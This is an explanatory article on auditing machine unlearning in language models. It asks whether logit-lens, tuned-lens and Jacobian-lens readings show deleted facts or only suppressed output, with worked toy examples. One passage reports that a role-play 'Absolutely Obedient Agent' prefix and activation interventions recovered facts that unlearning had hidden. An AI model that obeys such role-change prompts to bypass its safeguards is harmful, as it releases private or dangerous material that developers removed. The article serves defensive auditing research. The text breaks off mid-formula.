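# Do logit-lens tests measure the facts a language model stores, or only what it is about to say?

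## What does it mean for a language model to hold a fact?

A large language model learns facts during training and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can't read these facts directly from the weights, so they have to test whether a model holds a particular one. This matters most in machine unlearning, where a developer tries to remove private or dangerous material from a trained model and then has to show that it is gone. One common test uses the logit lens, a technique that translates the model's internal state partway through a computation into a list of likely next words. If the right answer appears in that list, the model evidently holds at least part of the fact. If it doesn't, the fact may be gone, or the model may still hold it in a form that does not yet point to any word.

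In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained a model to unlearn the sport of every basketball player in a dataset of 1,567 athletes, while keeping the sports of the baseball and football players. The prompt was an athlete's name followed by "plays the sport of". In one run, they updated only the components with the largest estimated effect on the output. Accuracy on the basketball players fell to 0.0%, but when the question was multiple choice between four sports, the model still picked basketball 76.7% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. In another run, they updated only the early layers that attach a sport to the player's name. Accuracy on the original prompt fell to 0.2%, and the model picked basketball only 11.0% of the time in multiple choice.

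On the prompt used for training, the two models look the same. In the first, the link between player and sport seems to have survived but no longer reaches the output. In the second, the link itself seems damaged, though the 11.0% needs careful interpretation. A model with no information should score about 25%, but every correct answer here is "basketball", so a model could score lower just by avoiding that word. A general tendency to choose it would also inflate the 76.7%.

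### From tokens to logits

To say where a fact might sit, one needs the parts of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay them out in the way most of this literature does. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector. At every token position it then keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. For position $i$ and layer $l$:

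$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

The term $a_i^{l}$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions. No other component moves information between positions. The term $m_i^{l}$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, which works on one position at a time. Its first matrix compares the incoming vector with thousands of learned patterns. Its second matrix holds one output vector per pattern, and the layer adds up these vectors, weighting each by how strongly its pattern responded.

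After the last layer $L$, the model takes the vector at the final position $n$ and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$z_v = x_n^{L} \cdot u_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

(A rescaling step before the unembedding makes no difference here.) Only the final vector at the final position enters this formula. Information that an early layer writes at the position of an athlete's name affects the answer only if later components move it to the final position and turn it towards the correct column of the unembedding. The middle layers can therefore hold a lot of information that doesn't affect the output.

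### Four claims in one sentence

"The model holds the fact" can stand for any of the following, and each calls for different evidence:

- The weights encode the association between the player and basketball.
- On a given prompt, some activation (a vector that the model computes while it processes that prompt) carries the association.
- The model can express the fact, meaning that some prompt leads it to output the answer.
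- A specified procedure can recover the fact from the model.

In practice, one of these claims can be true when another is false. A model's weights may encode an association that no activation carries, because nothing in the prompt triggered it. The reverse can happen when the prompt states an association that the weights do not encode. Whether the model expresses an association also depends on how one picks words from its probabilities. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while also assigning a high probability to Olympia. The paper also reports that, on questions drawn from the database DBpedia, Llama-3-8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and among its top five 57.9% of the time.

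Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate storage from expression using only models' behaviour. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and let $g(q)$ be the share of correct answers a model gives to question $q$ over repeated attempts, excluding answers their grader could not settle. They define a model as encoding a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ for at least one prompt that closely resembles the original Wikipedia passage. The model knows the fact only if $g(q) > 0.5$ for all four ordinary questions about it, two of which give the object and ask for the subject. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

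That is good evidence that a wrong answer often reflects a failure to access a stored fact, but it is a weaker measure of what the weights contain. A correct completion of the passage shows that the model had stored the association, barring a lucky guess, but a wrong one could mean that the prompt was not close enough to the training text. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have missed some encoded facts, which their models could work out by reasoning but not reproduce in context.

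A second approach reads the activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge relative to a scoring method $S$, which can be any function that uses the model to rate a candidate answer. For a question $q$ with correct answers $a$ and plausible wrong answers $\tilde a$, the degree of knowledge is the fraction of pairs in the right order:

$$K_q = \frac{\#\{(a,\tilde a) : S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\}}{\#\{(a,\tilde a)\}}$$

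An external method may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may use its activations. The internal method here was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Across about 1,700 questions and three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe ranked answers better than any external method. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 samples.

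Those cases show that much more can be recovered from a model than it expresses. But the probe has an easier task than generating text, because it is given the true answer as a candidate and only has to identify it. The fourth claim therefore has to specify the procedure used to recover the fact. Rephrasing a question adds almost nothing, a probe adds training on other facts, and retraining the model changes its weights. The more a procedure adds, the harder it is to tell whether the model already held the fact. Gekhman and colleagues guard against the worst form of this problem by requiring that a scoring method with trainable parameters has not been trained on the fact being tested.

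### Vocabulary-aligned and attribute-level knowledge

The second claim, that an activation carries a fact, covers two situations, and what a logit-lens test can find depends on which one applies. We call information vocabulary-aligned knowledge if it lies along the unembedding directions of its answer tokens, so that applying the unembedding early already gives "basketball" a high score. We call information about a property of the subject attribute-level knowledge if later layers or a trained decoder can use it, whether or not applying the unembedding reveals it.

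In a toy model, the residual stream has three coordinates. The logit for "basketball" depends on the first and the logit for "football" on the second. An early layer marks basketball players with a large value in the third coordinate. This changes neither logit, so applying the unembedding at that stage reveals nothing about sport, although a classifier with access to the third coordinate could sort the players perfectly. A later layer then copies the third coordinate into the first, making "basketball" the top prediction. In a real model, almost any direction raises the logits of some tokens, so the marker would too, but those tokens might have nothing to do with basketball.

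The two kinds of knowledge overlap by definition, since later layers can also use vocabulary-aligned information, and they overlap in real models too. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied the output projection to GPT-J's vector at the name of the American football player Joe Montana, at layer 22 of 28. The top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", although at that position the model had not yet received a question about his sport. A logit-lens test can therefore sometimes detect attribute-level knowledge well before the model needs it for an answer.

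Neither term is standard. The nearest distinction in the literature is between two stages of recall, fact lookup and attribute extraction, which Guo and colleagues adopt from Geva's group and others. During fact lookup, layers add a subject's attributes to its representation. During attribute extraction, later components move the requested attribute to the final position and raise its token's logit. These stages are defined by when something happens in the network, so they don't correspond to the two kinds of knowledge, which differ in the form of the information. For example, lookup produces Joe Montana's "football", but that information is still vocabulary-aligned.

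### Unlearning and what it should produce

For unlearning, a model's training data is divided into a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds everything else. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional aim as making the original model, which was trained on both sets, indistinguishable from a retain model trained only on the retain set. This comparison is usually impossible for a commercial language model, because training a second one from scratch costs too much.

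TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by using invented people. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. A researcher finetunes an existing model on all 200, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since no earlier training data can mention these authors, the researcher can make a retain model with little compute by finetuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors. This convenience has made TOFU what *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the "de facto testbed" for the field, and Qiu and colleagues list about thirty later studies that use it.

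The retain model matters because a model that doesn't know the answers still scores above zero. Before Llama-2-7B had seen anything about the authors, it scored 0.364 on ROUGE, a measure of how much of the reference answer a response reproduces, probably because the answers repeat words from the questions. After finetuning it scored 0.985. Maini and colleagues therefore judge forgetting by the truth ratio, which for each question divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the true one, with a correction for length. They then run a statistical test for whether the distribution of these ratios differs between the unlearned model and the retain model. They tried four early methods, and no model passed even when it had only two authors to forget. The models that did well on larger forget sets had become unusable for other purposes.

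The methods that recur in later audits differ mainly in what they train towards.

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and raises the loss on the forget set, which makes the true answers less probable.
- Gradient difference, or GradDiff, does the same and at the same time lowers the loss on the retain set.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a substitute, such as an invented answer, to the true one.
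- Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tested on TOFU against variants of gradient ascent, drops the substitute and only pushes the true answer's probability below its level in the original model.
- "I don't know" training teaches the model to answer forget-set questions with a refusal.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction.

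Of these methods, only RMU sets its target inside the network. The others compute their loss from the output and don't specify which change in the weights should reduce that loss.

### Why behavioural tests cannot separate deletion from suppression

Suppose again that an early layer marks basketball players and a late layer turns the mark into a high logit for "basketball". One edit could delete the fact by removing the weights that write the mark. Another could suppress it by leaving those weights alone and making the late layer lower the "basketball" logit. Both edits satisfy a loss computed only from the output, and both give the same probabilities on the training prompt, so measuring that output cannot distinguish them. Other prompts can distinguish them only if they reach the mark by a route that the second edit left open, as multiple choice did in the basketball case.

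A model trained to answer "I don't know" may still hold the fact, and Maini and colleagues ask how anyone could tell from its refusal. They also warn of an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model's most probable answer becomes wrong while the probability of the true answer stays the same. The truth ratio detects this illusion because it uses probabilities, but it too depends on the chosen questions and on the last step of the computation.

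Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, found both outcomes in one set of experiments. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn facts about 30 public figures and scored its answers with ROUGE. Training the model to answer "I don't know" lowered its score from 0.794 to 0.456. Adding a prefix that told it to play an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" raised the score to 0.805, so most of the apparent forgetting was a habit of refusing to answer.

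Gradient ascent looked far more thorough. The score on the plain questions fell to 0.274. It was 0.157 with the same prefix and 0.024 with related questions and answers added to the prompt. The team then intervened on the activations. They added random noise to the target's name, measured how each layer's activations differed from normal, and added that difference back while the model generated its answer. The score rose to 0.538. ROUGE is a rough measure here, since some models scored higher after unlearning than the original had, so 0.538 can't be read as the share of facts recovered. Still, it is nearly twice the score on the plain questions, and an auditor who used only hand-written prompts would have concluded that gradient ascent had worked.

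## What does the logit lens measure, and what can it miss?

A transformer normally applies its unembedding once, after the last layer. In 2020, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist also applied it to the vectors between GPT-2's layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, recount that the resulting predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from layer to layer. This is the logit lens. For the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $i$, it gives each token $v$ the score

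$$\tilde z_v^{\,l} = \mathrm{Norm}(x_i^{l}) \cdot u_v$$

Here $u_v$ is the token's column of the unembedding, and Norm is the rescaling step. In its simplest version, Norm divides the vector by the typical size of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Researchers then report the token's probability after a softmax, or its rank in the vocabulary.

To see what this score leaves out, Belrose and colleagues write the model's real logits in terms of the same intermediate vector:

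$$z_v = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(x_n^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\big(a_n^{k}+m_n^{k}\big)\Big)\cdot u_v$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' outputs to zero, so a reading at layer 12 is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. Belrose and colleagues call the choice of zero somewhat arbitrary. If the later layers add nearly the same vector for every input, the model can come to depend on that vector, which the lens omits.

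A logit-lens reading can therefore differ from the model's answer. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on interpretability tools for non-experts, points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first at any layer. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes logit-lens results as an approximation of what the final layer could decode linearly, which is much less than the vector contains.

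### Direct contributions and total effects

The same product can score a single component. The final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added, so if one holds the rescaling fixed at the value $\sigma$ that it took on this prompt, the logit splits into separate terms:

$$z_v = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x_n^{0}\cdot u_v + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_n^{l}\cdot u_v + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_n^{l}\cdot u_v\Big)$$

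Here $u_v$ includes the learned factors of the rescaling. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit. Researchers also apply the product to the output vectors in an MLP layer's weights, to see which tokens each neuron makes more likely when it is active.

A component's direct contribution includes only what goes straight from it to the unembedding. Its total effect also includes how it changes what later layers do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For the direct contribution, they multiplied each layer's output by the unembedding. For the total effect, they replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts, let the rest of the model run and recorded how far the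 top token's logit fell.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller, and outside the late layers the two measures correlated only weakly. Other layers were compensating for the removed one. In the examples they show, removing an important attention layer led a later one, layer 20, to contribute much more than before. Some late MLP layers normally lower the top token's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was gone.

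Direct contributions can also credit a component that has no real influence on the answer. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which six of the eight attention heads in one layer removed about 91% of what a head in the first layer had written. One of their prompts ended "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom". The early head's direct contribution favoured "bottom" over "top". But when they gave that head unrelated text as its input, its contribution stayed the same, so it can't have been using the prompt to choose the word. The head's output favours "bottom" on all sorts of text, and later heads remove most of that output. This was one head in one small model, though McGrath and colleagues saw signs of similar erasure in a much larger one.

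### A worked example

The toy model from the previous section shows what these differences mean for an unlearning test. Suppose its vocabulary has only two tokens, "basketball" with unembedding vector (1, 0, 0) and "baseball" with (0, 1, 0). For simplicity, we ignore the rescaling and the token positions. A lookup layer writes (0, 0, 2) for a basketball player and (0, 0, −2) for a baseball player. An extraction layer then takes the third coordinate, $x$, and adds $(x, -x, 0)$.

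After lookup, a basketball player's vector is (0, 0, 2). Both logits are zero, so the lens gives "basketball" a probability of 0.5, which is what it would give with no information at all. A linear probe that checks the sign of the third coordinate identifies every player's sport correctly. After extraction the vector is (2, −2, 2), and the lens gives

$$p(\text{basketball}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.982$$

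The lookup layer's direct contribution to the "basketball" logit is zero. Its total effect is 2, because without it the extraction layer would add nothing.

A developer could make this model "forget" the sport in at least three ways: by disabling the extraction layer, by adding a late layer that subtracts whatever is in the first two coordinates, or by setting the output of the lookup layer to zero. In the table below, the lens and output columns give the probability of "basketball" for a basketball player. The probe column gives the accuracy of a probe on the third coordinate, tested on equal numbers of players from both sports.

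| Version | Lens after lookup | Lens after extraction | Probe | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.982 | 100% | 0.982 |
| Extraction disabled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Late layer cancels the answer | 0.5 | 0.982 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Lookup zeroed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |

All three edited models give the same output, but only the one with its lookup zeroed has lost the information. An auditor can detect the late cancellation with the lens by reading a layer between extraction and the final subtraction. But the lens readings are the same for the model with no extraction, which still marks every player's sport, and the model with no lookup, which doesn't. An auditor who treated 0.5 as evidence of deletion would therefore be wrong about the model with no extraction.

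The cancelled version also reproduces the problem that Janiak and colleagues found. Its extraction layer adds 2 directly to the "basketball" logit, but removing that layer changes nothing, because the late layer then has nothing to subtract.

### Why a fact can be present when the lens finds nothing

In the toy model, the third coordinate has no effect on the logits. Real unembeddings rarely have a direction like that, because they have far more tokens than coordinates (32,000 versus 5,120 in LLaMa2 13B), but some directions barely affect the logits.

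Cancedda (2024) studied the directions that affect the logits least in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*. A singular value decomposition splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much a step along each one changes the logits as a whole. Cancedda called the bottom 5% (256 directions in the 13B model) the dark subspace, and suspected that models might use it to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction.

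The model does use these directions, but mainly to handle excess attention. An attention head has to distribute a fixed amount of attention even when no earlier token is relevant, and models learn to send the excess to the first token in the text. In LLaMa2 13B, an early MLP layer marks that token with a very large vector that lies almost entirely in the dark subspace. When Cancedda removed the dark part of this layer's output, the model's predictions became much worse. When he instead swapped dark components between texts and left the first token unchanged, the predictions no longer became much worse.

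This shows that a model can depend on a signal that the logit lens barely detects, but not that models store facts in that signal. If the dark components at the other positions carried much text-specific information, exchanging them should have increased the loss more. But the loss was averaged over 405 ordinary web texts, so a few missing facts would hardly change it.

The logit lens can also miss a fact that lies along directions with a strong effect on the logits, because an earlier layer may use different directions for that fact than the final layer does. Suppose an early layer stores "basketball" as a rotated copy of the final direction and a later layer rotates it back. The output is unaffected, but the lens shows unrelated words at every layer in between. Belrose and colleagues call the gradual version of this representational drift. In Pythia 12B, they found that the statistical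 structure of the residual stream was less similar between layers that were farther apart. On their example text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

Unlearning could make this worse. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that it can alter the geometry of the residual stream without removing the association. RMU is an obvious candidate because it changes the activations for forget-set text. If the lens no longer recovers the answer after such training, the association may still be present in a form the lens can't decode.

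Common words can also crowd out an answer that the logit lens would otherwise show. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to the vectors that three language models produce as summaries of a text. The top tokens were mostly frequent words with little connection to the subject. Wu and colleagues traced these words to a limited set of directions at the two extremes of the unembedding's spectrum. Removing those directions improved the vectors' performance on a standard benchmark by up to 14.1%, without further training. The original vectors therefore already held useful information about the texts, and a list of their top ten tokens would have missed much of it.

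### Facts without a token of their own

The lens can score only tokens, and many facts do not correspond to a single token. A model might use the property "retired before the age of thirty" in many different answers, but no column of the unembedding represents it. Answers of several tokens cause a milder version of this problem. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows a common convention and scores only the first meaningful token of the reference answer. For "New York City" that token may be "New", which would also fit New Orleans and New Zealand.

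The choice of token also affects the layer at which an answer seems to appear. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracked answers of one to three tokens through the layers of several models, using only questions the models answered correctly. In answers longer than one token, the first token reached the top ranks at much later layers than the tokens after it. If a model is asked where the Statue of Liberty is and has already written "New York", it can guess "City" while knowing little about the statue. An auditor who scores later tokens may therefore be testing how well the model completes a phrase. An auditor who scores the first token may miss the answer by stopping several layers too early.

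A vector may also contribute to the right answer by controlling what later layers compute. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this with function vectors on 12 tasks and six models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Nadaf computed each vector as the difference between a model's average activations on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving a country's capital, and on prompts without them. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can get the model to perform the task.

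In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, adding the vector produced correct answers more than 10% of the time, although the right token appeared in the logit lens's top ten for at most 10% of examples at any layer. Even function vectors that raised accuracy above 90% projected to incoherent lists of words. The vectors worked best when Nadaf added them at layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable with the lens only around layers 28 to 32.

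The finding fits the toy model, in which lookup supplies something that a later layer has to convert, but it is not clean evidence of hidden answers. Nadaf took the lens readings from prompts without the added vector, so in some cases the model may have started looking for the answer only once the vector indicated the task. The steered model also had an easier test, because its answer could appear anywhere in a short generated text, whereas the lens had to find a particular token. A small neural network trained to read the activations recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the other five, neither the lens nor any other decoder Nadaf tried could find it.

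### Why the lens can find an answer that the model does not know

An audit can also produce a false positive, because the prompt can make the right token rank high even if the model doesn't associate the athlete with the sport. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the current input token in more than half of the layers. If an audit question contains the word "basketball", finding that word in the residual stream is weak evidence that the model associates the athlete with basketball.

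Gupta and colleagues found that models gather the plausible answers before choosing between them. On multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D rose to the top ranks within the first half of the layers, and the models used the remaining layers to pick one. The team confirmed this with activation patching. They took a vector from a model that was judging whether a text was positive or negative and put it into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they patched a later layer, it tended to answer "positive" or "negative".

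The phrase "plays the sport of" might by itself bring "basketball", "football" and "baseball" into the top ten for every name, including names absent from the model's training data. The lens reading would then show that the model has picked up what kind of answer the prompt calls for. It would be evidence of a stored fact about a particular athlete only if "basketball" ranked higher for basketball players than for other people, or higher than in a retain model given the same prompt.

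Early-layer predictions are also biased toward common words. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. By the last layer, the model had replaced roughly 80% of those early predictions. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, which corrects for some of the mismatch between layers, so the bias isn't simply a flaw of the raw projection. It matters for audits with common target words, because those words would reach the top ranks much more often than an unusual name.

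The way auditors search adds to the risk. Song and colleagues count an association as accessible if any of its tokens enters the top $k$ at any layer and position they examine. Suppose that an audit has five target tokens and looks at ten layers and twenty positions, which makes 1,000 chances to find a match. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in random order, a given token would be in the top ten with probability 0.0002. The chance of at least one match would then be

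$$1-(1-0.0002)^{1000} \approx 0.18$$

The real figure could be much higher or lower. Adjacent layers give similar readings, which reduces the number of independent chances of a hit, but tokens related to the prompt are far more likely than random ones to rank high. A raw hit rate therefore needs a baseline. Song and colleagues use a retain model and unrelated decoy targets as baselines, and in their audit the signal exceeded what the decoys produced.

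Even a real match doesn't show that the model uses the information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that the logit lens is correlational, because it projects an activation without testing what the decoded tokens do in the model's computation. In the toy model with the late cancellation, the lens correctly finds "basketball" in the middle of the model, but the output no longer depends on it. That result is still useful for an unlearning audit, since removing the last layer would bring the answer back, but it isn't evidence about how the edited model produces its current output.

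### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to correct for drift between layers. For each layer, they train a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ that convert the intermediate state into the form that the unembedding expects:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l x + b_l)$$

The matrix can rotate and stretch the vector, which handles a change of directions. The added vector stands in for whatever the later layers contribute on average, which the logit lens had set to zero. Training minimises the difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the lens's prediction and the model's own final prediction:

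$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\big\|\,p_{\text{lens},\,l}\big)\Big]$$

In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average word probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less of this bias and predicted text better than the logit lens in every model family compared. Removing the directions that most influenced the tuned lens from the model itself tended to change the model's output disproportionately, so the lens relied at least partly on the same features as the model.

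The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, so its training never uses the correct answers. Belrose and colleagues consider this an advantage over an ordinary probe, which may learn a fact from its training labels that the model didn't have. It is also a limitation for auditing unlearning, because a tuned lens trained on a model that no longer gives the answer is trained not to give it either. In the toy model without extraction, the final output is always 0.5, so a lens that doesn't use the third coordinate can match it perfectly.

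Similarly, at an athlete's name, the tuned lens learns to predict the next token, which might be "plays" or a comma. This training doesn't specifically reward preserving the athlete's sport, even if a later attention head will use it. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found in *What do your logits know?* that tuned-lens readings still kept much of the information that probes could recover from the residual stream, though their tests used questions about images.

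An auditor can keep the lens from learning to copy the unlearned model's output by training it on the original model and applying it to the edited one. Belrose and colleagues tried a transfer of this kind from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model finetuned from it. On general text, the transferred lens's divergence from Vicuna's own output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna, and on chat data they found no significant difference. But Vicuna was not trained to suppress anything, and a method that deliberately changes the activations for forget-set text could make the old lens much less accurate on that text.

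Nadaf also tried a tuned lens on 14 of the gaps between steering and decoding, and it closed only one. This lens could rescale and shift each coordinate but couldn't mix coordinates, so in the toy model it could not have moved the mark from the third coordinate into the first. The check therefore rules out differences of scale between layers, but not a rotation.

### The Jacobian lens

A different correction uses the model's own later layers. Song and colleagues take the Jacobian lens from Gurnee's research group and describe it as a linear approximation of the computation that remains. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and each entry gives the change in one coordinate at a later layer $T$ when one coordinate at layer $l$ changes slightly. The lens averages this matrix over generic texts and pairs of positions, then applies it to the intermediate vector before the unembedding:

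$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,p,\,p'\ge p}\left[\frac{\partial x_{p'}^{T}}{\partial x_{p}^{l}}\right], \qquad \tilde z_v = \mathrm{Norm}\big(J_l\,x_p^{l}\big)\cdot u_v$$

Unlike the tuned lens, it needs no training to match an output distribution. It also includes effects on later positions $p'$, so it can in principle detect information at an athlete's name that attention heads later move to the end of the question.

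In the original toy model, the extraction layer adds the third coordinate to the first and subtracts it from the second. Its Jacobian is the same for every input:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&-1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The logits become 2 and −2, so the lens now gives "basketball" a probability of 0.982 immediately after lookup, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary logit lens. If an auditor applies this matrix to the model with extraction disabled, it again recovers the answer, because that model still writes (0, 0, 2). On the model with lookup zeroed, it gives 0.5. The original model's matrix therefore distinguishes the two edits, which the logit lens could not do.

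The edited model's own map does not reveal the surviving mark. Without extraction, nothing changes between lookup and the output, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix, the vector remains (0, 0, 2), and the lens gives 0.5. An auditor who recalculates the Jacobian after unlearning may therefore lose the connection that would have revealed the mark. Keeping the original map avoids this loss, but it assumes that the edited model still stores information in the same directions.

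How much this matters in a real model depends on how much the edit changes the averaged Jacobian. The developer in the toy example disabled extraction for every player. If an edit had disabled it only for a few players in the forget set, a Jacobian averaged over generic text would barely change, and the edited model's own map would still recover their sport. Song and colleagues recalculated their lens after unlearning and report that the signal remained stable, which would fit narrow edits like this.

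Averaging can also weaken a connection that the model uses only occasionally. Suppose the toy model performs extraction only when someone asks about sport, which happens in 1% of the texts used to calculate the Jacobian. The entries of 1 and −1 in the third column shrink to 0.01 and −0.01, the logits to 0.02 and −0.02, and the probability of "basketball" to 0.51. "Basketball" still ranks above "baseball", which is one reason to look at ranks instead of probabilities. With a full vocabulary, however, many unrelated tokens could easily outrank it.

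According to Song and colleagues, Gurnee's group checked the Jacobian lens by steering, removing and swapping representations while models processed ordinary text. Those experiments support the lens as a way to find concepts a model is ready to express, but they did not involve models trained to stop expressing a concept.

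## Where does a model look up a fact, and where does it turn it into a word?

The toy model had one layer that looked up an athlete's sport and another that turned it into a word. The closest real counterpart is in *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. Each prompt gave a completed example about golf, then ended in a phrase like "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team kept only athletes whose sport the model predicted with more than 50% probability, so the posts cover facts it recalls well, plus perhaps a few lucky guesses.

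### From a name to a sport

Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" identifies an athlete on its own, so the model first has to combine them. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the earlier name tokens to the position of the last one. The vector there then identifies the athlete, but a linear classifier still can't reliably recover his sport from it. For athletes with two-token names, replacing this step with a sum of one vector per token reduced accuracy only slightly.

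The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then look up the sport. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an idealised MLP lookup in which one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and a single large weight connects it to an output that stands for "in San Francisco". Pythia instead spreads the work over five layers. When the DeepMind team replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, the sport remained almost as easy to recover, so the MLPs could do most of the lookup without further information from other positions. Even when the team gave the model only a name, with no question, they could still read the athlete's sport from the last name token fairly accurately.

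To find the components that turn the sport into a word, the team replaced each component's output with its output on a prompt about a player of a different sport. They did this only along the direct path to the unembedding. A few attention heads at the end of the prompt had a large effect, and they mostly attended to the last token of the player's name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16.

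An attention head multiplies the vectors it copies by a fixed matrix, $W$. The team could therefore build a classifier for the three sports from the model's own weights, with no training:

$$s_v = (W x)\cdot u_v = x\cdot (W^{\top}u_v)$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the last name token and $u_v$ is the unembedding vector of the sport $v$. When this classifier replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Applied to earlier layers, it reached about 90% accuracy by layer 6.

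Apart from the rescaling step, this is the logit lens with $u_v$ replaced by $W^{\top}u_v$. Like the original model's Jacobian in the toy example, such a classifier could read the third coordinate, which the logit lens missed. The 90% figure means that by layer 6 the sport lies along directions that this head can convert into words. It doesn't show whether the ordinary logit lens would also find the sport at that layer. The classifier's task was also easier than that of most lens audits, because it only had to rank three sports.

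Head 20 copied the sport to the end of the prompt, but it also often attended from the name's last token to that same token and wrote its output there. Several of the other important heads then relied on that output. Since the output points towards the words for sports, the name position should contain the sport in vocabulary-aligned form after layer 16, even though the answer comes several tokens later. Some of the conversion into words therefore seems to happen before the information leaves the name position.

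### How much of the lookup is already visible as words?

Much of the evidence for a lookup stage comes from vocabulary projection itself. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used it to study the output vectors stored in MLP layers. If an MLP adds the vector $v_i$ with weight $m_i$, the probability of each token $w$ changes as follows, leaving out the rescaling step:

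$$p(w \mid x+m_i v_i)\ \propto\ e^{x\cdot u_w}\; e^{m_i\,(v_i\cdot u_w)}$$

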